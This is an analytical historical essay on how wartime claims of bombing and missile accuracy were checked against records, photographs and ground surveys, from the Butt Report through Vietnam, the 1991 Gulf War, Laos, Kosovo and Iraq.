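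The air staff also produced an estimate of their own, dated 22 September. It started from the damage that German bombers had done to Britain. On the night of 14 November 1940 Coventry had received about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. An "index of activity" for the city fell by 63 per cent the next morning and took 35 days to recover. The planners reasoned that four or five such raids in succession would bring activity to nil, and that a sixth would put the town beyond recovery. They then applied the Coventry scale to 43 German towns with 15 million people between them:

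- One ton for every 800 people came to 18,750 tons a month.
- On the assumption that 25 per cent of the aircraft sent out would attack the target, Bomber Command had to send 75,000 tons.
- At three tons per aircraft, this took 25,000 sorties a month.
- A squadron of 16 aircraft could fly 100 sorties a month, so the job needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers.

Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

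The arithmetic is correct, and 25 per cent was a reasonable guess for some places. Scientists at Bomber Command later estimated that 23 per cent of the aircraft sent to inland German towns outside the Ruhr had reached the target area in the seven months before new navigation equipment arrived. But 25 per cent was far too high for the Ruhr. If one aircraft in ten had reached its target there, the plan would have needed 10,000 bombers, and more still because Butt's one in ten left out the aircraft that never attacked. Bomber Command sent out 400 on a night of heavy operations in November 1941.

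The weakest step was predicting the collapse of 43 towns from one raid on Coventry. In a study of ten German cities, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that production suffered a moderate setback after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities, where the raids did relatively little damage. City raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production, which kept rising. After the raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943, however, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, warned that more attacks like them might bring a rapid end to the war. The Survey also judged the heavier raids from late 1944 to be significant, though it could not separate their effect from the other causes then crippling German industry.

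Churchill was sceptical, and remarked that before the war the authorities had provided 750,000 beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. But he also misused Butt's result. In a note to Portal on 27 September, he wrote that "only a quarter of our bombs hit the targets", and concluded that perfect accuracy would make the bomber force four times as strong. Butt had found that a quarter of attacking aircraft came within five miles of their targets in Germany. The share of bombs that hit their targets must have been much smaller, so the gain from perfect accuracy would have been much larger.

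### What the measurements changed

One result was better navigation. In September 1941 Bomber Command set up a permanent section of scientists to analyse its raids. They compared the crews' reports with photographs taken at the moment of bombing and with later pictures of the damage. They measured success as the share of all aircraft sent out that attacked the target area, which corrected the flaw in Butt's ratio.

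In March 1942 bombers began to use Gee, which let a navigator work out the aircraft's position from radio pulses sent by ground stations. The scientists compared the seven months before Gee with the first five months of its use. The share of aircraft reaching the target area rose from 33 to 44 per cent for German coastal towns and from 23 to 29 per cent for inland towns outside the Ruhr. The difference in seasons may account for some of the gain, but the scientists found an improvement in every kind of weather and moonlight.

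Gee could bring crews near a target but was not accurate enough for aiming bombs. According to the Canadian government's official history *The Offensive at Risk*, even a good fix placed an aircraft only somewhere within a diamond three to four miles long. When 69 bombers attacked Cologne in April 1942 with orders to bomb by Gee alone, some of the bombs landed ten miles away.

Crews were also confident when they were wrong. After a raid on Mannheim on the night of 19 May 1942, many reported definitely that they had reached the town, and some described its features and its river. The photographs showed that nearly the whole force had bombed forest fires, and possibly decoy fires that the Germans had lit.

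The other result was a turn to area bombing. Bombers could not reliably hit a factory, so the RAF would aim to destroy whole city districts, which they could hit. The air staff's plan of September 1941 already favoured this approach, and a directive of 14 February 1942 made it policy. Six weeks later Bomber Command attacked Lübeck, a poorly defended port that was easy to find and full of old timbered houses. Crews claimed 191 attacks on the city centre. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged 1,976, and more than 90 per cent of them were homes. It was an outstanding success by the new standard, although crews had become no better at hitting a factory.

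Butt had shown that night attacks on precise targets were failing. What to do instead depended on how German industry and civilians would respond to bombing, which photographs of bombers' positions could not show, and on whether it was acceptable to target people's homes. Officials with the same evidence disagreed. Cherwell wanted to make German workers homeless. Patrick Blackett, a leading naval scientist, calculated that Cherwell's estimate of what this would achieve was 600 per cent too high. Blackett and Sir Henry Tizard, the air staff's scientific adviser, wanted Bomber Command to do more against German submarines. Mr Justice Singleton, the judge the government asked to settle the matter, concluded in May 1942 that Bomber Command could not yet bomb accurately enough to damage submarine factories and that nobody could predict how accurate it would be in 18 months.

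Studies of German raids on Hull and Birmingham found that they had reduced production by no more than 5 per cent. One officer had concluded from the bombing of Bristol that workers' morale was more vulnerable than factory buildings, but withdrew the finding because morale had recovered very quickly. According to the Government of Canada's history, neither Portal nor Sir Arthur Harris, the new head of Bomber Command, changed course.

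The Americans kept to daylight precision attacks in Europe for most of the war. In Japan the US air force switched to area bombing at night, much as the RAF had done. Precision raids from high altitude had produced little by January 1945, when LeMay took over the bombers based in the Mariana Islands. On 9 March he sent them over Tokyo at night, at between 4,000 and 9,200 feet, with incendiary bombs. They burned about a quarter of the city and killed some 84,000 people. Later air forces tried to solve the accuracy problem with guided weapons, which led to new claims about accuracy.

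## Combat firings and official claims audited: Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch, so its makers could promise that nearly every shot would hit. In 1968 the US Navy investigated why its missiles brought down so few aircraft over Vietnam. After the 1991 Gulf War, Congress's auditors compared claims about the bombing of Iraq with the military's files. Scientists, officials and the manufacturer also argued for most of a decade over how many Iraqi missiles the Patriot system had stopped.

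### Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

From June 1965 to September 1968, American pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles in about 560 engagements in Southeast Asia, bringing down about one aircraft for every ten firing attempts. The Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why the rate was so low, and his team set out its findings in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), known as the Ault Report.

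The pilots had two main missiles. The Sidewinder usually homes on the heat of an aircraft's engine. The Sparrow follows radar waves that the fighter bounces off the target, so a hit depends on the fighter's radar and computer as well as the missile. The Sidewinder did better in combat, and the team put most of its effort into the Sparrow.

Earlier reviews had each examined one part of the problem, such as training, and repeated the same recommendations while results stayed poor. Ault's team asked five questions that followed a missile from the factory to the repair shop, starting with whether industry was delivering a well-made product. The team found that companies built about what the Navy specified and paid for, but that the Navy had tended to set goals for quality where it should have set requirements. Factory tests concentrated on the missile alone and did not simulate combat. The missile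 control system in the newest fighter, the F-4J, ran for only five to ten hours on average before failing.

The team then asked whether depots were sending good missiles to the ships. A faulty Sparrow guidance unit took 270 to 296 days to come back from repair, and about 31 per cent of all the units were in that pipeline. Nobody systematically checked stored missiles as they aged, so the Navy did not know how good its stock was.

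On the ships, the team examined whether crews launched aircraft and missiles in the best possible condition. Trained people were scarce, and the same crews also handled bombs. "Missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs," the team wrote. The F-4J's control system could test itself, but at one base the self-test traced a fault to the right component only 18 per cent of the time.

The fourth question was about the aircrews, and whether the system suited the combat they faced. Engineers had designed it to hit a large bomber flying straight at high altitude, but over Vietnam the targets were small fighters turning at low altitude. A missile can reach its target only from certain distances and angles, which pilots call the firing envelope. The fighter's computer calculated the envelope for the wrong kind of target, so pilots had to judge it by eye. Even experienced pilots on an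 instrumented range took about half of their simulated shots from outside the envelope.

Finally, the team found that overhauled equipment was about as good as new equipment, but that new equipment was not good enough. Nobody overhauled the control system in the older F-4B until July 1968, although analysts had repeatedly identified it as the key to a successful Sparrow shot.

The team also broke the Sparrow's success rate down by stage, using the Navy's tests of newly made missiles, practice firings by fleet crews in the United States, and combat records.

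| Stage | New missiles | Fleet practice | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's control system works | 87% | 57% | not separable |
| Missile works | 82% | 65% | not separable |
| Both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor lights | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The kill probability is the product of the last four stages. Improving only one of them would not have helped much. If the motors had lit as reliably in combat as in the tests of new missiles, the kill probability would have risen from 13 to 17 per cent. If crews had fired as correctly as in those tests, it would have risen to 19 per cent, and if control systems and missiles had worked as well as new ones, to 27 per cent. All three improvements together would have raised it to 52 per cent. This fits the team's conclusion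 that it had found no single great flaw, only "a virtual jungle of problems".

Ault's team wrote that kills per missile were below "expected or desired levels", but did not give the kill probability the Navy had expected before the war. The closest substitute is the 57 per cent for new missiles. While the team was working, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat, and none brought down an aircraft. Twelve failures in a row would happen about once in 25,000 times if the true kill probability were 57 per cent, and about once in five if it were 13 per cent.

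An audit of this kind can show at what stage shots fail, partly because it is fairly easy to see whether the target goes down. It is less able to identify causes inside the missile. Combat missiles carried no instruments that transmitted data, so the team could not tell a failed missile from a failed control system, and it asked the Navy to look into fitting transmitters.

The team also wanted more practice missiles, instrumented ranges, a yearly test firing from every fighter, and an advanced fighter school at Miramar in California. The school opened in 1969 and became known as Topgun. The Sparrow's kill rate in combat rose from 8 per cent in the 1960s to 51 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War. (The 8 per cent probably covers a different set of firings from the 13 per cent in the table.) So a gap between test and combat can narrow a great deal once somebody has measured it. It is harder to say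 how much of the gain came from better missiles and training, because the enemy had changed too. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, noted in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that Iraq put up almost no opposition in the air.

### The bombing of Iraq

The United States and its allies bombed Iraq and Iraqi forces for 43 days from 17 January 1991. Television showed laser-guided bombs, which steer towards the reflection of a laser beam pointed at the target, flying into buildings. The Pentagon and the manufacturers quoted high success rates, and GAO spent three and a half years checking these claims. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) is the public summary of a classified report, and the 1997 volume released about 85 per cent of the previously secret material.

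The auditors combined an Air Force research group's history of strikes on 862 strategic targets, which listed the aircraft and bombs used on each, with the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime battle damage assessments. They could match the two sets of records for 357 targets. They counted a target as fully successful if the agency's last report on it judged that the attack had met its objective and no further strike was necessary. Of the 357 targets, 190 met this standard. The auditors also interviewed more than 100 pilots.

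These records have serious gaps. Several types of aircraft often bombed a target before anyone assessed the damage, so nobody could say which bomb had caused it. In most cases, nobody confirmed the damage on the ground.

The best-known claim was about the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Pentagon told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs dropped by F-117s, or 80 per cent, had hit their targets. GAO checked the F-117 wing's own database, which listed slightly more hits, 1,677. For 535 of these, or 32 per cent, the video evidence was missing or something else in the database cast doubt on the hit. In 360 cases the database also gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aim point, in one case about 540 feet. There was no video for 96 hits, and for another 69 the video was faulty or did not show the impact. In 49 cases the analysts' remarks contradicted the score, as in "Hit on wrong bunker".

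The wing had changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training it scored any bomb without video as a miss and considered a bomb more than three feet off a gross error. During the war it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy.

If all 535 doubtful hits were misses, the rate falls from 80 to about 55 per cent. That assumption is too harsh, and GAO offered the resulting figure only as a lower limit. Half of the recorded miss distances were about 16 feet or less, close enough for a 2,000-pound bomb to wreck many kinds of target. Counting the bombs in that half as hits gives a rate of about 64 per cent.

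GAO's second adjustment was for planned strikes in which no bomb was dropped. F-117s dropped bombs on only 1,702 of 2,271 planned strikes, or 75 per cent, and bad weather stopped most of the others. Multiplying 75 per cent by the limits of 55 and 80 per cent gives a 41 to 60 per cent chance that a planned strike would hit its target. Planners need that figure to decide how many aircraft to send, and Bomber Command's scientists had made a similar correction after the Butt Report.

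The 41 to 60 per cent figure does not measure the same thing as the Pentagon's 80 per cent, which is a share of bombs dropped. The comparable range is 55 to 80 per cent. GAO's covering letter nevertheless compares 41 to 60 per cent with the Pentagon's 80 and calls both a bomb hit rate. The Pentagon made the same mistake, to its own disadvantage, when it commented on the draft that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target.

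Lockheed, which built the F-117, claimed that on the first night of the war the aircraft struck 37 high-value targets and collapsed Iraq's air defences. The Air Force wing that flew the F-117s recorded hits on 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets were part of the air defence system, and F-117s hit nine of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed 11 of the 15 and judged that eight needed another strike. On the fifth day Air Force intelligence still described the system as "down but not out".

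Texas Instruments advertised its newest guidance kit for laser-guided bombs with the words "one target, one bomb". GAO picked 20 targets that each had a single aim point, such as a bunker, a bridge or a radar. Aircraft had dropped at least two of these bombs on each target, four on average and ten at most. The Pentagon replied that most of these targets were so strong that even a direct hit would not usually be enough, and GAO agreed. Some bombs were unnecessary, however. At Tallil airfield, at least seven hit one bunker, although cockpit video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage.

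GAO's most quoted figure is that each successfully destroyed target received an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs. This is weaker evidence about guided bombs than the sample of 20, because one "target" could be a whole airfield or factory with many aim points, and the records did not show how many. The average for guided bombs ranged from 0.8 tons for anti-aircraft missile sites to 43.9 tons for airfields and similar targets.

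Manufacturers had also promised all-weather performance, and Grumman described its A-6E bomber as destroying targets in any weather, day or night. Pilots told the auditors that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously impaired their infrared cameras, television sensors and lasers. Radar worked in all these conditions, but in bad weather crews could use it only to drop unguided bombs. The Gulf had its worst winter weather in 14 years, and clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the 43 days.

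After losing aircraft to guns and small missiles in the first days, commanders kept most crews above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. The number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day to about 1.5, but targets became even harder to see. F/A-18 pilots, sometimes seven miles from their targets, found even aircraft hangars hard to recognise. Other pilots could not tell a tank from a truck or see whether a vehicle had already been destroyed.

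The Pentagon reported a 98 per cent launch success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile. That matches the share of launched missiles that reached cruising flight, 282 of 288, and does not measure accuracy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in April 1991 that 85 per cent had hit their targets. Later analysis by the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, found that about as many Tomahawks had failed to arrive as had hit, so the hit rate among the missiles they could assess was at most about 50 per cent.

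### Did the best weapons get the hardest targets?

The Air Force Association, which campaigns for air power, replied to GAO in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996). It argued that commanders had saved precision weapons for the most difficult and important targets. F-117s had flown 2 per cent of combat sorties but attacked more than 40 per cent of the strategic targets. By its count, each destroyed target had taken an average of 2.2 guided weapons, compared with 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam, and the second weapon was often used in case the first failed. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, added that GAO had divided credit for damage equally among all the strikes between one damage report and the next.

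Kaminski's objection is valid against any ranking of aircraft. GAO found that F-117s took part in 1.4 fully successful outcomes for every outcome that fell short, about the same as the much cheaper F-16 at 1.5. GAO credited both aircraft when both had bombed the same target. F-117s were also assigned many of the buried and reinforced targets, so similar ratios do not mean equal ability. GAO itself warned that these ratios did not allow direct comparisons.

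Comparing F-117s with F-111Fs, which were older bombers without stealth, helps test the argument about hard targets. Both attacked the same 49 targets with guided bombs. The F-111Fs reported hitting the target in 85 per cent of their strikes and the F-117s in 80 per cent.

However, the F-111Fs dropped 2.1 bombs per strike and the F-117s 1.1, and an F-111F strike counted as a hit if any one of its bombs hit. If each bomb hit or missed independently, the strike hit rates imply that a single bomb hit about 59 per cent of the time from an F-111F and 75 per cent from an F-117. Bombs in the same strike probably tended to hit or miss together, which would narrow the difference. The auditors could not verify the F-111F's hits either, and the two aircraft may have met different defences on different nights.

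The reply is a good defence of guided bombs in general, since even four bombs for one bunker is an enormous improvement on 9,000. But it does not explain why the F-117 wing counted hits that no video confirmed. It also does not justify "one target, one bomb" or "any weather", because the advertisers made no exception for hard targets or cloud. Checking claims against records is a good way to expose this kind of overstatement, but it cannot establish the true hit rate if the people who kept the records did not know it.

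### The Patriot and the Scuds

The Army developed the Patriot missile to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. In 1991 its target was the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraq had lengthened to fly about twice as far. To protect the people below, a Patriot had to destroy the Scud's warhead or make it fall harmlessly. Either result was hard to confirm because the Scuds tended to break up on their own as they fell.

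On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!", a rate of 98 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The Army's own rate fell from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

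The Army's final success rate for the Patriot, 59 per cent, combines 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia with 40 per cent in Israel. That is roughly 26 successes in 44 engagements, about 28 of them over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. An engagement means one Scud, however many Patriots the crews fired at it. Crews fired 158 Patriots during the war, so if the Army had counted successes per firing attempt, as the Navy did in Vietnam, its own figures would give a rate of about 16 per cent.

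The Patriot's success rate counts only Scuds that crews fired at, so it omits the system's worst failure of the war. On 25 February 1991, a Scud struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to software. An error in the tracking calculation grew the longer the computer ran, and after more than 100 hours the radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The record of Scud engagements also did not measure the danger to friendly aircraft, some of which Patriots shot down in 2003.

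The Army had little evidence for its scores. Its crews mostly ran the Patriot without data recorders, apparently because commanders feared that the devices would cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer inspected the sites of about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army's scorers still gave a result for all but two engagements and marked their confidence as high, medium or low. They also counted some engagements as successes because they judged that a Patriot had deflected the warhead or weakened its explosion. But Scuds that no Patriot had touched also broke up and landed as duds, so a dud was weak evidence that a Patriot had worked.

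GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to a House subcommittee in April 1992, concluded that the two main documents behind the scores did not support the project manager's claim of 70 per cent. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported that Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service told the same hearing that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill".

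In September the auditors published another report with the main title *Operation Desert Storm* (GAO, 1992), in which they graded the evidence. They found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of engagements. Another 16 per cent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Together these make up about 11 engagements, while the Army counted 26 successes. The 9 per cent is a minimum, since a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead without leaving proof that anyone collected.

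Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of many of the engagements, which the Army had not used as evidence. He reviewed more than 140 tapes and found 31 attempts to intercept a Scud, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). In 24 of them the Patriot clearly missed. In the other seven its fireball covered the Scud, and Postol judged two or possibly three of these to be hits because the light reflected from the Scud changed as it came out of the fireball. None of the tapes showed a destroyed warhead, and in two cases an explosion on the ground followed the hit. Lewis and Postol published a fuller version of the analysis in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993).

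The 24 misses alone do not contradict the Army's figures. If one Patriot in six succeeded, about 26 of 31 attempts would fail, and a Scud that escaped one Patriot could still be stopped by the next. The Army and Postol disagree about the hits, which should have destroyed or disabled about five Scuds on the Army's figures but destroyed no warheads on Postol's reading.

Experts whom GAO consulted, some of them from the Army and industry, thought the tapes too poor to support any conclusion:

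- A television camera records 30 frames a second, while the Army's test cameras record 120 to 250. The two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other between one image and the next.
- One camera gives no depth, so it cannot measure the distance between two objects.
- The missiles themselves were invisible against the night sky.
- Broadcasters had pooled their tapes and may have spliced different engagements together.
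- Postol put the apparent width of a Patriot's fireball at more than 100 metres, but a photograph from a daytime test showed a burst of about ten.

The objection about the fireball seems to confuse its actual size with its apparent size on the tape. Postol estimated that the fireball had a radius of five to eight metres, which roughly agrees with the photograph. The 100 metres was how large it looked on the tape, probably because of glare. The slow frame rate is a serious problem for the seven close cases. It matters much less for wide misses, since an error of 70 metres can't turn a miss of several hundred metres into a hit, and Postol's estimates ranged up to more than 1,800 metres. GAO agreed with the critics that the tapes were unreliable, but it had not done its own technical review of them.

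The American Physical Society, the main body of American physicists, set up a panel to examine the dispute, and Sullivan and colleagues reported its findings. They found the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting". They also found that the scores from the tapes flatly contradicted the Army's, and concluded that the Army should have used the tapes. Two employees of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, and a third author replied at length in Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. The panel did not calculate its own success rate. The Army's scores for individual engagements were still secret, so outsiders could not compare them with the tape scores Scud by Scud.

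Better evidence existed in Israel, where investigators went to the craters soon after each attack. The Israeli government had not released their studies by 1999, but several people described the results. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence journalist who had interviewed officials, told Congress in 1992 that the studies showed one or two destroyed warheads at most. In 1993 Moshe Arens, the defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, the wartime commander of the armed forces, said on Israeli television that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's figure of 40 per cent would have meant about six interceptions.

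## Ground surveys of places that were bombed

The Israeli investigators who went to the Scud craters in 1991 could see what had landed. Investigators on the ground can tell a tank from a wooden decoy, or find that a vehicle listed as destroyed is not there. Neighbours can tell them who lived in a house and what those people did. But visits usually have to wait until the fighting has moved on. In Laos, where American aircraft bombed North Vietnam's supply routes for years, they were hardly possible.

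### Igloo White

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a web of roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the South. From late 1967 the US Air Force watched it with a network of sensors and computers called Igloo White. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked:

- Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail in strings of five or six. Some were microphones that hung in the trees, but the commonest type stuck in the ground and detected vibrations.
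- Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers held a map of the trail and the position of each sensor.
- As a convoy set off one sensor after another, the computers worked out its direction and speed, and so when it would reach a given point.

In one type of operation, Commando Bolt, controllers sent waiting aircraft to bomb that point at the predicted time. If no trucks came, the crews bombed other targets the centre had picked for the day, according to a study of the air war in Laos in 1970–71 by Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime research programme.

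Often nobody saw the trucks, and the sensors could not locate each one exactly, so crews used weapons that covered an area. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs also set the sensors off. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to cause false alarms and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the sensors that detected human sweat. Nalty (2005) adds in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's own history, that the North Vietnamese may have played recordings of truck noises.

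Across the whole campaign, the Air Force claimed 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and about 20,000 in 1970–71. AC-130 gunships, which mostly found their own targets, accounted for 12,741 of the 1970–71 total. Commando Bolt crews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 strikes on moving convoys between October 1970 and April 1971, or about one truck for every eight strikes. Weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of these strikes in roughly the same period. Project CHECO notes that analysts thought the crews' reports were conservative, but General Slay of the Air Force later doubted that anyone could prove the operation had killed a single truck.

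Between December 1969 and June 1970 the Air Force received requests to check 4,747 claimed truck kills with photographs. Most of the photographs were good, but they confirmed only 171 kills, or 3.6 per cent. This is a minimum, because some coordinates were wrong and the North Vietnamese moved wrecks under the trees.

A test on the ground explained part of the gap. AC-130 crews had been counting a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it, and as damaged if the shell landed just short. Near the end of the 1970–71 season, gunships fired at ordinary American trucks at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam while observers checked the results. The near misses did little more than flatten tyres, and some direct hits caused only minor, easily repaired damage. The Air Force then required a truck to explode or burn before crews could call it destroyed, though a burned truck was not always a total loss.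 Under that rule, it estimated that the gunships had destroyed 4,595 trucks that season instead of the 10,112 they had reported.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had discounted the claims for years. In November 1967 the US ambassador to Laos, William Sullivan, predicted that North Vietnam would lose every truck it kept for the trail by the end of the year. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967) replied that pilots could not always tell a destroyed truck from a damaged one, that some trucks appeared in more than one report, and that the North Vietnamese repaired many or stripped them for parts. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed to count 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. For that November, this turned 531 destroyed and 198 damaged into about 450 real losses.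 (*Igloo White* mistakenly describes the formula as a 75 per cent discount.)

Even the reduced figures were probably too high. Pilots reported more than 54,000 trucks destroyed from 1965 to 1971, which the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) reduced to nearly 48,000 using the formula. But the CIA also estimated that North Vietnam imported only 36,400 trucks in those years, and that its stock grew from between 10,000 and 12,000 to between 18,000 and 23,000. If those estimates are right, North Vietnam lost only about 23,000 to 30,000 trucks from all causes. The CIA warned that it might have undercounted imports, in which case losses could have been higher.

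According to the *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* (1971), which condenses a report by two Senate staff members, most government officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims of destroyed trucks by about 30 per cent. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in *Igloo White*, later defended the claims, arguing that the number of trucks claimed destroyed in Laos roughly matched the number imported. If losses had equalled imports, the stock of trucks would have stayed the same, but the CIA estimated that it had about doubled.

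Ground troops did see part of the trail in February and March 1971, when South Vietnamese forces advanced into Laos. The Air Force learned that there were far more usable roads than it had expected, and that trucks and tanks were using routes that did not show up in aerial photographs. This weakened the evidence on both sides. Photographs could miss wrecks, so the count of 171 was too low. The counts of trucks entering Laos, which critics had used to argue that the claims were impossible, were also too low.

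### The tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999. Yugoslav forces then left Kosovo, and investigators were able to search the ground within weeks. The Pentagon had announced that air strikes had disabled around 120 tanks. Dejevsky (2000) reports in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* that a team from the US and other allied air forces searched for the evidence on foot and by helicopter.

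The official study, which General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, presented that September, gave a figure of 93. According to Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, this was the number of tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO had destroyed or damaged, and there was physical evidence that 26 were destroyed, including 14 tanks. In May 2000 *Newsweek* accused the Air Force of suppressing an earlier report that showed far less damage. The magazine had a draft from the survey team that recorded 58 accurate strikes on targets of all kinds, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed.

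| Count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' claims | hits on tanks | 181 |
| Wartime announcement | tanks disabled | about 120 |
| Official study, September 1999 | tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed or damaged | 93 |
| Physical evidence | tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed | 26 |
| Physical evidence | tanks destroyed | 14 |

The pilots' figure comes from a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine defending *Newsweek*.

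The 26 vehicles for which there was physical evidence should be compared with the other 67, which the study credited on evidence from "multiple sources", including tracks on the ground, as The Independent reported at the time. Comparing 14 with 93 misleadingly suggests that NATO inflated its kills nearly sevenfold, because the 14 leaves out self-propelled guns and vehicles that were only damaged.

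The survey team's count was bound to be low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) points out that the team went to Kosovo to learn what different munitions did to the equipment they hit, so it studied the equipment that was still there. The draft, dated 3 August 1999, used data collected in July, according to the magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. By then, the Yugoslav army could have towed away damaged tanks for repair or scrap, either during the campaign or as it withdrew in June. If the team found no tank at a strike site, the pilot might have missed, there might never have been a tank, or someone might have removed the wreck.

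The official total could be too high for other reasons. Two pilots may hit the same tank, and according to the letter, officials reclassified 16 strikes, first logged as multiple hits on the same targets, as separate kills. Outsiders were also largely unable to check the study's other sources. The 26 is best read as a minimum and the 93 as the most that NATO's evidence could support.

Decoys cause overcounting because a hit on one can look like a hit on a real tank. Pilots may also attack the same decoy several times, since it has no fuel or ammunition to burn and can look undamaged. In Laos, abandoned trucks sometimes served as accidental decoys, although most of the trucks that crews attacked in 1970–71 were moving. A NATO pilot recalled seeing more and more decoys as the war in Kosovo went on, and describing each of the targets he had attacked to the survey team before it set out (NDU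 Press, 2019). Survey teams can easily recognise the remains of a decoy on the ground, unless its owners have cleared them away.

The pilot also remembered Yugoslav forces driving between villages in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow pilots to attack. At many places where pilots had reported destroying a tank or an armoured personnel carrier, the survey team found several wrecked vehicles, both military and civilian. It thought crews had probably mistaken many of the civilian ones for military targets.

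### Khan and Gopal in northern Iraq

A ruined house gives little sign of who lived there, so visitors have to ask. Azmat Khan, an investigative journalist, and Anand Gopal, a reporter and sociologist, did so in Iraq, where a US-led coalition had been bombing the Islamic State group (ISIS) since August 2014. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the coalition had acknowledged by November 2017 that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157.

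Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes, according to Common Dreams (2017). To estimate a rate, they needed a sample that did not depend on earlier complaints, so they looked for every strike in selected areas that ISIS had held. This sample contained 103 strikes, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Khan and Gopal went door to door in Mosul, interviewed witnesses and survivors, and visited the base in Qatar from which the coalition ran the air war.

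To check the strikes against the coalition's own logs, Khan and Gopal also sent it the GPS coordinates of every place they visited and asked whether it or the Iraqi air force had bombed there (*The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings*, 2018). An Air Force captain at the coalition told them the military had "100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed", but they found that this was not always true.

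In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal concluded that one in five of the 103 coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, about 31 times the official rate. The 103 strikes were not a random sample of the campaign's 14,000, because Khan and Gopal chose the areas. Strikes on towns are likely to kill more civilians than strikes on vehicles in the desert, so the rate may not apply to the whole campaign. Even if the sample had been random, its size would leave a margin of error from 12 to 28 per cent. Utrecht University, summarising Khan's work, nevertheless gives the figure as one in five of all US air strikes in the period.

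The finding discredits the official one even if it does not apply to the whole country. If nearly all of the 103 were coalition strikes, about 20 of them killed civilians. That equals almost a quarter of the 89 such strikes the coalition acknowledged across Iraq, in a sample of less than 1 per cent of its strikes. Either Khan and Gopal happened to choose extraordinarily deadly areas or the coalition missed a great many cases, and the second is much more likely.

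Witnesses can be wrong or dishonest. Relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, and neighbours may be afraid to admit that ISIS used a building. Some strikes were more than a year old when Khan and Gopal arrived, because ISIS had controlled the area until then. Other errors would make the count too low. Families who fled were not there to interview, and a strike that killed everyone in a house left no survivors to describe it. Khan and Gopal could partly check accounts against local officials, bomb fragments and satellite pictures, but they had no independent register of ISIS members.

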